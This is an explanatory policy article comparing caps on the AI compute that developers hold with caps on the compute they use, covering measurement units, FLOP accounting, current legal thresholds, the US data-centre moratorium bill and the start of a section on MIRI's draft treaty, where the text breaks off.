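# Capping the AI compute a developer holds versus capping the compute it uses

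## What is the difference between capping compute held and capping compute used?

A compute cap limits the computing power that a company may devote to developing AI. A government, or a group of companies acting together, can limit either the hardware a developer has at its disposal or the amount of calculation it carries out for some purpose, such as research. The difference is like that between limiting how many lorries a haulier may run and limiting how many miles they may drive. People have proposed both as ways to slow AI development, particularly AI research that AI systems themselves carry out.

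Computing power, or "compute", attracts policymakers for practical reasons. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) find it much easier to govern than the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. A large AI facility is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. Chips are also countable, and a handful of firms dominate the main steps in making them.

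### From chips to computation

Developers train and run AI models on processors called AI chips or GPUs. The basic unit of these chips' work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

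Most fleets mix several kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, the H100 being an Nvidia chip that became a common yardstick. The method in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) is to divide each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware and models.)

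Chips fall well short of their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The fraction of peak speed they achieve, called utilisation, is typically 30–50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the group's model database. The guide gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose training took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s each. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

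The same multiplication links the two kinds of cap:

computation used = capacity held × time × utilisation

The compute a developer holds is a stock, meaning the capacity it has at a given moment, whether or not that capacity is in use. The compute it uses is a flow, which adds up over a period. Capacity and utilisation can both change during that period, so total use is C = ∫ H(t) u(t) dt, where H is capacity in FLOP/s and u is utilisation. A cap on holdings limits H, while a cap on usage limits C or the part of C that goes to a named activity.

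### An illustrative firm

Imagine a developer with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers (1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Which speed to use is one of several measurement problems that a cap's drafters would have to settle. At the 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the fleet performs 4 × 10^20 FLOP every second, or about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. Suppose the firm divides that year's compute as follows.

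| Use | Share | H100-equivalents | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 65% | 650,000 | 8.2 × 10^27 |
| Customers | 25% | 250,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| Other work | 10% | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Research here covers three activities. The firm runs experiments, mostly small ones, to find better algorithms and training data. It runs its own models as research agents, which write code, launch experiments and read the results. It also carries out the large training runs that produce new models. Serving customers means running finished models for paying and free users. The remaining tenth goes to work such as safety studies and monitoring for misuse, and some of it sits idle.

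The firm is about as large as a real frontier developer was at the end of 2025. Median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, with Anthropic at 1.19 million, though the margins of error are wide. These fleets grow fast (OpenAI's grew roughly seventeenfold in the two years to December 2025), so a developer with a million H100-equivalents would rank lower today.

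The split is also illustrative. It is close to an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of the company's compute and customers take 19%. Idle chips account for 7%, and misuse monitors and other research for 4% each. The last 2% is customer traffic that the company later trains on. Some real developers probably give research a smaller share. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and about half for running models in 2025, and that research had taken the larger share the year before.

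A cap on compute held makes sense only if it counts all the hardware at a developer's disposal, rented or owned. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Capacity can therefore move from one company to another by contract, without anyone moving a machine. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A cap on owned hardware would have missed that transfer.

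### Why AI-driven research raises the question

As long as people do the research, the supply of skilled staff and the supply of chips both limit a developer's progress. AI agents ease the staffing limit, because a developer whose models can do research can add researchers by running more copies on the same chips that run its experiments. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that, in competition between countries, more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. Better research then yields better models, which do better research. People who worry about this loop see limiting compute as a way to slow it, since both the AI researchers and their experiments depend on compute.

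The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) brought the worry to a wide public on 28 July 2026. Soon afterwards, the programmer Simon Willison noted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They warn that automated research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

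IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the case for pacing in August 2026 and found that its best-supported premise was that companies are approaching automated research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028, and a simple forecasting model from the evaluation group METR projected that over 99% of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032. It was less clear whether partial automation had already made models improve faster. Anthropic's own measurements showed its recent models on a steeper trend, while independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of that month. The arguments that automation would bring serious risks, and that pacing is a good answer to them, rested more on reasoning than on data. IFP still thought preparation was worthwhile, partly because a frightened government without a plan might do something cruder, such as banning new data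 centres.

The letter is a request for tools, and the statement does not mention compute. Nearly four months later, the policy writer Anton Leicht could still complain in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing. It could mean, among other things, capping compute, limiting which models may assist with research, or limiting the risk a company may run.

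### Four kinds of cap

Four terms recur in the debate:

- A **holdings cap** limits the AI hardware that a developer has at its disposal at any one time.
- A **usage cap** limits the computation that a developer may spend on a named activity over a set period.
- A **training-run cap** is a usage cap on the FLOP that may go into a single model.
- A **share cap** is a usage cap written as a percentage of all the compute that the developer uses.

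Suppose a regulator wants to halve the illustrative firm's research compute, from 8.2 × 10^27 to 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The obvious holdings cap would halve the firm's fleet, to 500,000 H100-equivalents. If the firm kept 65% of its chips on research, its research compute would halve, but so would the compute for customers and all its other work. However, the firm chooses the split. If it stopped serving customers and doing other work, it could use all 500,000 chips for research, compared with 650,000 before, and research compute would fall by only 23%. If it also raised its utilisation from 40% to 50%, those chips would do as much research as 625,000 did before, and the cut would be about 4%.

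No firm would do this lightly, since customers pay for the chips. The example is extreme, but it shows the difference between what a holdings cap limits directly and what its supporters want to limit. To guarantee the halving at 40% utilisation whatever the split, the regulator would have to cut the fleet to 325,000 chips.

A usage cap limits research directly. The regulator allows 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year for research, and the firm can go on serving customers as before, or serve more of them with the chips it has freed. But somebody must distinguish research from everything else inside the company, which is much harder than counting chips. The firm also keeps its hardware, so it could return to full-speed research as soon as the cap ended or it decided to cheat.

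A holdings cap also limits how fast the firm can compute at any moment, while an annual allowance limits only the total for the year. The firm could use up its 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP in about four months by devoting its whole fleet to research. Anyone worried about a short, intense burst of AI-driven research would want a shorter accounting period or a limit on hardware.

Share caps have their own weakness, because the compute they allow grows with the firm's total. Larsen and Dean model a cap of 15% on research that makes models more capable. That would cut the illustrative firm's research compute from 650,000 H100-equivalents to 150,000. If the firm then quadrupled its fleet, as OpenAI did in 2024 and again in 2025, the cap would allow 600,000, close to the original 650,000. A share cap can also be set through minimums for all other uses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*,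 which appeared shortly after the letter, suggests that companies give at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for research that makes models more capable.

The training-run cap is the narrowest of the four. If it were set at 10^26 FLOP, the firm's yearly research compute would still be enough for 82 runs of the maximum size, and the cap would not limit experiments or research agents at all. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs.

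### Caps and the thresholds in present law

Several governments have already set FLOP thresholds that developers may cross freely but that impose duties on those who do, so they are not caps. In the European Union, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the timetable in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The illustrative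 firm would pass the European threshold in about seven hours if it used its whole fleet.

The United States had a similar rule under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required them to report computing clusters above a certain speed, a rule that Heim and Koessler describe as a threshold for the "mere possession" of hardware. Both compute used and compute held have therefore triggered legal requirements.

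A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require paperwork and safety tests for any model trained with more compute than that, while a training-run cap at the same level would make the model illegal. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first notable model to pass 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and that on current trends about 30 would have done so by the start of 2027.

That difference means the number needs stronger justification. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter". They see training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look but too crude to decide alone what a developer must do about them. Their argument counts against a training-run cap, which would ban a harmless large model and permit a dangerous small one. It has less force against a cap on total research compute, because the case for that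 cap depends only on the weaker premise that a developer with less compute makes slower progress, and does not require ranking individual models by risk.

No law in force in December 2026 appears to cap either quantity, though the evidence is indirect and an obscure state provision is hard to rule out. In November 2026, the people drafting caps still wrote about them as future measures. Larsen and Dean discuss what would help "if regulation later mandates pacing", and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, hope to restrict research compute "perhaps via legislation or voluntary commitments". US export controls come closest to a holdings cap, since they restrict which foreign buyers can obtain advanced chips, but they do not limit how much compute an American developer may hold.

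## In what unit should a cap be written?

The unit of a cap determines how a developer can gain compute without exceeding the cap. For example, a developer can buy faster chips if the cap counts chips, or chips that do more computation per watt if it counts watts. The table compares seven candidate units. A holdings cap could use any of the first four, and a usage cap could use chip-hours or FLOP. Either cap could use money, since a regulator could limit spending on hardware or on computing time.

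| Unit | What it measures | Who can observe it | What it misses | Progress that weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Pieces of hardware held | Chip sellers, cloud companies, site inspectors | How fast each chip is | Any faster chip |
| H100-equivalents | Peak speed relative to an H100 | Anyone with an inventory by chip type | Memory, links between chips, utilisation | Better memory and networking |
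| Watts | Electricity the fleet can draw | Utilities, data-centre operators | How much computing each watt buys | More efficient chips |
| FLOP/s | Peak speed in a stated number format | Anyone with an inventory by chip type | The same as H100-equivalents | Better memory and networking, faster modes in other formats |
| Chip-hours | Time that jobs occupy chips | The developer and its cloud provider, from job logs | How fast each chip is and how hard it works | Faster chips, higher utilisation |
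| FLOP | Arithmetic performed | The developer; outsiders can estimate it | How much each operation contributes | Better algorithms |
| Money | Price of hardware or computing time | Accountants, tax authorities | Discounts, cheap in-house chips | Falling prices |

Better algorithms weaken a cap written in any of the seven units, because they let a developer achieve more with the same hardware and the same amount of arithmetic. They are the main problem only for a cap written in FLOP.

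### One firm in seven units

Suppose the illustrative firm's million H100-equivalents consist of 300,000 H100s, 200,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s and 295,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents and a Trainium2 as 0.66. Including its share of the servers and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, a GB200 2,090 and a Trainium2 870. The table assumes a rent of $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, Epoch AI's median estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024.

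The last column covers the case where a regulator freezes the cap at the firm's current figure and the firm then replaces every chip with a GB200.

| Unit | The firm today | Fleet the cap would allow after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 795,000 | 2.0 million H100-equivalents |
| H100-equivalents | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Watts | 1.11 billion (1.11 GW) | 1.3 million |
| FLOP/s, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^21 | 1.0 million |
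| Chip-hours per year | 7.0 billion | 2.0 million |
| FLOP per year | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.0 million, at the same utilisation |
| Rent per year | $17 billion | Depends on rents |

The firm could double its compute by changing supplier if the cap were on chips or plain chip-hours, and increase it by about a third if the cap were on watts. OpenAI's growth shows a similar gap, as its data-centre power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about fourfold each year.

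Even the number of chips depends on what counts as one. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI puts the same shipments at 3 million, because each Blackwell package holds two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces. A cap that didn't define "chip" could be off by a factor of two.

Power has the same problem. An H100 draws about 700 watts. The rest of its server raises that to about 1,275 watts, and other computing equipment raises it to about 1,450. Cooling and losses in the building add about 14% more, based on the average Epoch AI uses for specialised AI facilities. A cap of 1 GW would therefore allow about 1.4 million H100s if it covered only the chips, 690,000 if it covered all computing equipment, and 600,000 if it covered the whole site. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025,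 but not which of these the figure covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers computing equipment, which leads to its estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the figure covered whole facilities, OpenAI might have had little more than a million H100-equivalents.

Spending is easy to audit but a poor guide to computing power. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI. But at the end of the year it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity and, on Epoch AI's median estimates, 68% of its H100-equivalents. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the spending covers the whole year and Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late. Epoch AI also suggests that the many Google and Amazon chips Anthropic uses are cheaper to use.

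Hardware prices differ even more. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on GB200s in the last quarter of 2025 bought about 1.8 times as much peak performance as one spent on H100s, and a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times as much. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its selling price as gross profit, and a company that designs its own chips can avoid much of that margin. A spending cap would therefore let Google acquire far more hardware than a rival that buys from Nvidia.

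### Number formats and sparsity

Chips calculate faster when they work with shorter numbers. The H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, double its 16-bit speed. The shorter format is less exact, so developers use it where rounding does little harm. A million H100s have a peak speed of 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10^21 at 8 bits, so a cap in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless it specifies a format.

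New number formats complicate the comparison because older chips may lack them. A GB200 has a 4-bit mode that reaches about 10,000 trillion operations per second, while an H100 has no 4-bit mode. If a regulator rated each chip by its fastest mode, a GB200 would count as five H100s instead of 2.53. How much this matters depends on how many developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. IFP faced the same uncertainty when it estimated how far unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would shrink America's lead over China in computing power. The estimated remaining lead ranged from 6.7 times to 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and the adoption of 4-bit arithmetic.

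The number format matters for usage caps too. If the illustrative firm moved all its work from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and kept its utilisation at 40%, the same chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^28 operations a year instead of 1.3 × 10^28. A cap in chip-hours would allow this increase. A cap in FLOP would prevent it, but would count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally even though 16-bit operations are more precise.

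Sparsity can double a chip's rated speed. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 also gives an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second, but the chip reaches it only when half of a model's numbers are zeros, arranged in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them. Most training does not meet that condition. A fair comparison uses the ordinary, "dense" speed for every chip, as Epoch AI does when it compares the Trainium2 with the H100. A cap should also count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, since some chips do much the same work with integers. Heim and Koessler count both.

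US export controls adjust for number format with a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. For the H100, that gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and almost the same at 16. The adjustment works as long as halving the number of bits doubles the speed. It fails for Nvidia's GB300, whose 4-bit mode is about three times as fast as its 8-bit mode, so the result again depends on the format.

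Total processing performance has also been the unit for something close to a holdings cap. Shafiq and Biewer (2026) point out in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how much of it many countries could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect.

### The double threshold of 2023

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models and another, in FLOP/s, for hardware. According to Harned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, owners had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in a single data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would need 29 days to train a model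 at the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

The order did not name a number format for the cluster limit, so 10^20 operations per second could mean about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed or about 101,000 at their 16-bit speed. An owner could also stay below the limit by spreading chips over several sites. With the illustrative firm's whole fleet split evenly across twenty data centres, each would have held 50,000 H100-equivalents, just under the limit at the 8-bit speed. Harned notes that researchers, including some at Google, were already working on ways to train a single model across distant machines. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, borrowed the order's speed figures but dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre.

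The federal order only required reports, so a vague unit did little harm. Under a cap, whether a company was allowed to keep half its chips could depend on how the unit was interpreted.

### Memory, and how to set conversion ratios

H100-equivalents work for mixed fleets only if the conversion ratios are sound. Epoch AI's ratios compare peak 8-bit speed, which is a reasonable guide to training but a weaker one to running a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory. The processor often has to wait for them, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic.

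The H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and IFP describes it as essentially an H100 with more memory. It still counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic is no faster.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start. This is a serious weakness in a cap written in H100-equivalents and meant to slow AI-driven research, because research agents are themselves models that have to be run. A developer whose fleet improved at the average rate could have kept its H100-equivalents constant and still run about 1.8 times as many AI researchers.

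Adding a limit on memory speed helps only with familiar designs. US export controls treat a chip more strictly once its processing performance reaches 21,000 or the bandwidth of its DRAM, the usual type of separate memory chip, reaches 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips from the start-up Groq keep their data on the processor itself and have no DRAM, so their DRAM bandwidth is zero. Yet Shafiq and Biewer report that these chips move data at 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. Nvidia has paid $20 billion to license the technology. Shafiq and Biewer conclude that analysts should model each type of chip separately instead of reducing them all to one number, which may be right for forecasting, but a cap has to specify a number.

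How many H100s a GB200 is worth depends heavily on the basis of comparison. It is worth 2.53 by 8-bit speed, about five by each chip's fastest mode, 1.44 by electricity, and about the same by price. Packaging also matters, because Nvidia rates the chips in a GB200 system 10% faster than the same B200 chips sold separately.

A wrong ratio favours whichever chip it underrates. Suppose a regulator caps holdings at 500,000 H100-equivalents and counts each GB200 as 2.0. A company could then hold 250,000 GB200s. If the correct ratio is 2.53, that is about 632,000 H100-equivalents, while a competitor that held only correctly rated Trainium2 chips would be limited to 500,000. Companies would soon notice and buy the underrated chip, so a small error could spread through the industry. Manufacturers would also have a reason to improve whatever the formula left out, such as memory or network links.

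One remedy is to use a separate ratio for each type of work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that rates chips for running models by their memory and the links between chips, as well as their arithmetic. A regulator could use such an index for research agents and 8-bit speed for training. This suits a usage cap because a job's log can show what the chips were doing. Under a holdings cap, the regulator has to choose a ratio before anyone knows how the developer will use the chip.

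### What belongs in a FLOP count

A count of FLOP avoids conversion ratios, since an operation is an operation on any chip. But drafters then have to decide which operations to include. The narrowest answer is the training run that produced the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends something close to this and leaves out discarded branches of development. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such rules would let developers move most of a project into exempt activities. They would count everything a developer spends on making a model, which covers several kinds of work:

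- **Failed and discarded runs.** If a developer trains ten candidates with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best one, the narrow count is 2 × 10^25 and the full count is 2 × 10^26.
- **Distillation.** A small "student" model can learn by imitating a larger "teacher". The full count includes training the teacher and producing the outputs that the student imitates.
- **Synthetic data.** Developers use existing models to write, filter and grade training material. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as the main training run, an unusually high share.
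- **Reinforcement learning.** Here a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. The count includes the attempts, and also the cost of building and running any model that does the scoring.

The Chinese company DeepSeek counted narrowly when it reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. That sum left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned, and Casper and colleagues call the accounting myopic. Legal rules have also differed on what to count. The EU's AI Act counts synthetic data, whereas the Biden order did not, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter.

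Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. A developer need not count the compute behind free, openly available models and data, partly because nobody can trace it reliably. Regulators could still count the compute behind anything the developer itself had released in the previous six months or so, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting that compute. The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Developers could estimate what they cannot measure, as long as they itemise their estimates in a report. Regulators would revise the rules as often as every quarter.

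These principles are for counting the compute behind a single model, and some of the difficulties disappear when the cap covers all of a company's research. Casper and colleagues admit that basic research is a grey area, because its results may go into many models or none, but a cap on total research compute includes it either way. The company's total also counts a teacher model only once, even if it has five students. A company-wide research cap still requires a boundary between research and other work.

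Heim and Koessler took the opposite view in 2024 and recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They reasoned that later fine-tuning usually needed about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, and that other companies often fine-tuned the same model again. Their argument was sensible for a reporting threshold at the time, but it is much weaker now because developers use far more compute after pre-training than they did then.

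### Equal FLOP, unequal results

Even a complete count gives every operation the same weight, although some improve a model much more than others. In the same article, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that probably grew out of it through extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have changed the scores very little if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed how the models are related, and o1-high also uses more compute on each answer. R1-Zero is cleaner evidence because DeepSeek published scores from a single run. Reinforcement learning raised its score on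 a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as the base model had taken.

Distillation produces similar differences. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance but took 3% as much compute to train.

Under a training-run cap, a developer could do less pre-training, use the freed compute for reasoning training and end up with a better model for the same total compute. A regulator might try to prevent this by giving reasoning compute a higher weight. But nobody knows the right weights, and Epoch AI stresses that the stages interact, since reasoning training works only on a model with a strong foundation. Epoch AI suggests, among other options, regulating whole organisations, which reduces the need to classify each stage of training. A cap on all of a developer's research compute does this. But the developer could still drop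 its least productive experiments first, so a 50% cut in research FLOP would probably reduce its progress by less than 50%.

### FLOP or weighted chip-hours?

Two proposals from 2026 choose different units for research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes adding up the FLOP of all research activities, including failed runs, and argues that limits on spending or chip-hours would be easier to game and would affect companies unevenly. Larsen and Dean use chip-hours instead. In their scheme, a company records the chip type and number of hours for every job, converts the hours to H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion ratios with each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks.

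Calero's objection is right about plain chip-hours, since an hour on a GB200 provides 2.53 times as much peak computing as an hour on an H100. Weighting removes most of that unfairness if the ratios are good and the logs record the type of chip, but some logs don't. A research cluster described on the University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page had delivered about 810,000 GPU-hours in the year to date, but its accounting system recorded only that a job had used a GPU, not which model. A developer with such logs would have to start recording chip types before it could comply with a weighted cap.

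The remaining difference between the two proposals is utilisation, which a FLOP count includes and weighted chip-hours leave out. Under a limit on chip-hours, as under a holdings cap, a company can get more computation by keeping its chips busier, though a company that is already efficient has limited room to improve.

A limit on FLOP has a larger gap, in the area where AI-driven research is most likely to grow. Chips that run agents may spend much of their time waiting for memory, and a FLOP count leaves out that time. Suppose a regulator halves the firm's research allowance to 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year, and the firm moves all 650,000 of its research chips to agents that achieve 10% utilisation. The chips would use about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, half the cap, so the firm would not have to switch any off. A limit of 2.8 billion H100-equivalent-hours, which also halves the firm's present research,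 would let it run only 325,000 chips all year. The 10% figure is an assumption, at the bottom of the range that Shafiq and Biewer give for poorly optimised work, and a company that served many agents from each chip could achieve higher utilisation. Even at 20%, however, the firm could run all its research chips and only just reach the FLOP limit.

Weighted chip-hours therefore look like the better unit for a cap on total research. FLOP remain the natural unit for a cap on a training run, because a developer can calculate a run's FLOP from the model's size and the amount of data, whatever chips it uses.

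Neither unit covers computing that a developer buys as a finished service, such as training data written by another company's model. The buyer seldom knows how many chips or operations were involved, but it knows what it paid. Calero would count such purchases as research whenever the results benefit research. Casper and colleagues would estimate the compute from its market price, and they also recommend a separate limit on cost. A developer can save compute by paying people to write its data, or save money by using compute to generate the data instead.

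## How would a cap on installed compute work?

Installed compute is the hardware at a developer's disposal, and the simplest way to cap it is to limit the total. A regulator sets the limit, say 500,000 H100-equivalents, and every developer files an inventory of its chips by type and location. A developer below the limit can add chips until it reaches it. A developer at the limit must give up old chips before installing new ones, and one above it must sell the surplus, end some leases or switch machines off.

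The more detailed published designs limit the size of individual clusters, the construction of data centres, or the production of chips. These limits only indirectly restrain the total compute a developer holds, and some hardly restrain it at all.

### Clusters, power and chip production

A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough to let them work on one job. Developers prefer to train their largest models on a single big cluster, because the chips constantly exchange results. A regulator could try to prevent such large training runs by limiting the number of chips in a cluster or the speed of the links between them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes several versions of these limits, including "fixed sets", in which chips can work together only in preset groups. The paper notes that proposals often use a cluster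 speed of 10^20 FLOP/s as a threshold, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order.

Limits on links are easier to impose at the level of a data centre than inside a chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives dozens of measures preliminary grades for how ready the technology is. Controls that a data centre applies, such as slower links or a remote off switch, get the top grade, which means no technical obstacle remains. Controls inside the chip get the lowest, which means no working prototype exists.

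A limit on electricity is cruder, because a firm can get more computing from the same power by using more efficient chips. If a regulator halved the illustrative firm's power and the firm switched to GB200s, the firm would lose only a third of its computing capacity.

Governments could also limit the production of AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest production quotas, and Barnett and colleagues describe a complete halt to manufacturing. The latter reason that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, citing forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. Rival countries could check the halt by watching a few dozen large plants, without seeing inside anyone's data centre. Barnett and colleagues think a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades even if nobody controlled the existing chips, provided it began early enough. That condition becomes harder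 to meet each year as the world's stock of AI compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025.

### The data-centre moratorium bill

The design closest to becoming law is a halt to construction. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the House version. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site the owner uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each.

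Twenty megawatts can power about 12,000 H100s, including cooling, or GB200s equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. An owner could not get around the limit by splitting a campus into smaller halls, because the bill treats connected sites under common control as one data centre.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect households and the environment from the effects of new data centres. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, which has no end date or compute target. American companies could not export computing hardware to AI data centres in a foreign country until that country had comparable laws.

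As a holdings cap, the bill would freeze the national stock of data centres without limiting each developer's share. Whether it would also freeze computing power depends on what counts as "upgrading". If owners could still replace H100s with GB200s in existing data centres, computing power would keep rising.

A leading developer could also grow by renting hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. With enough money, OpenAI and Anthropic could increase their compute several-fold before they ran out of existing chips to rent. A halt to chip production wouldn't prevent this either. Calero adds that a moratorium restricts the use of AI as much as research, including the use of specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts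 the shapes of proteins.

The bill's prospects have improved but remain poor. When its sponsors introduced it, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Associated Press, via PBS, 2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Data centres became a major issue in the November elections, mainly over energy costs and the environment, and Democrats won both chambers. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for Congress to pass the bill (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026).

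The House version has been in the Energy and Commerce Committee since June (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, still firmly opposes a pause (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the Democrat who may succeed him, threatened in July to seek a national moratorium unless AI gets guardrails (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration has promoted data centres, could veto it.

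### The MIRI draft agreement

The most complete design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would regulate training by the amount of computation:

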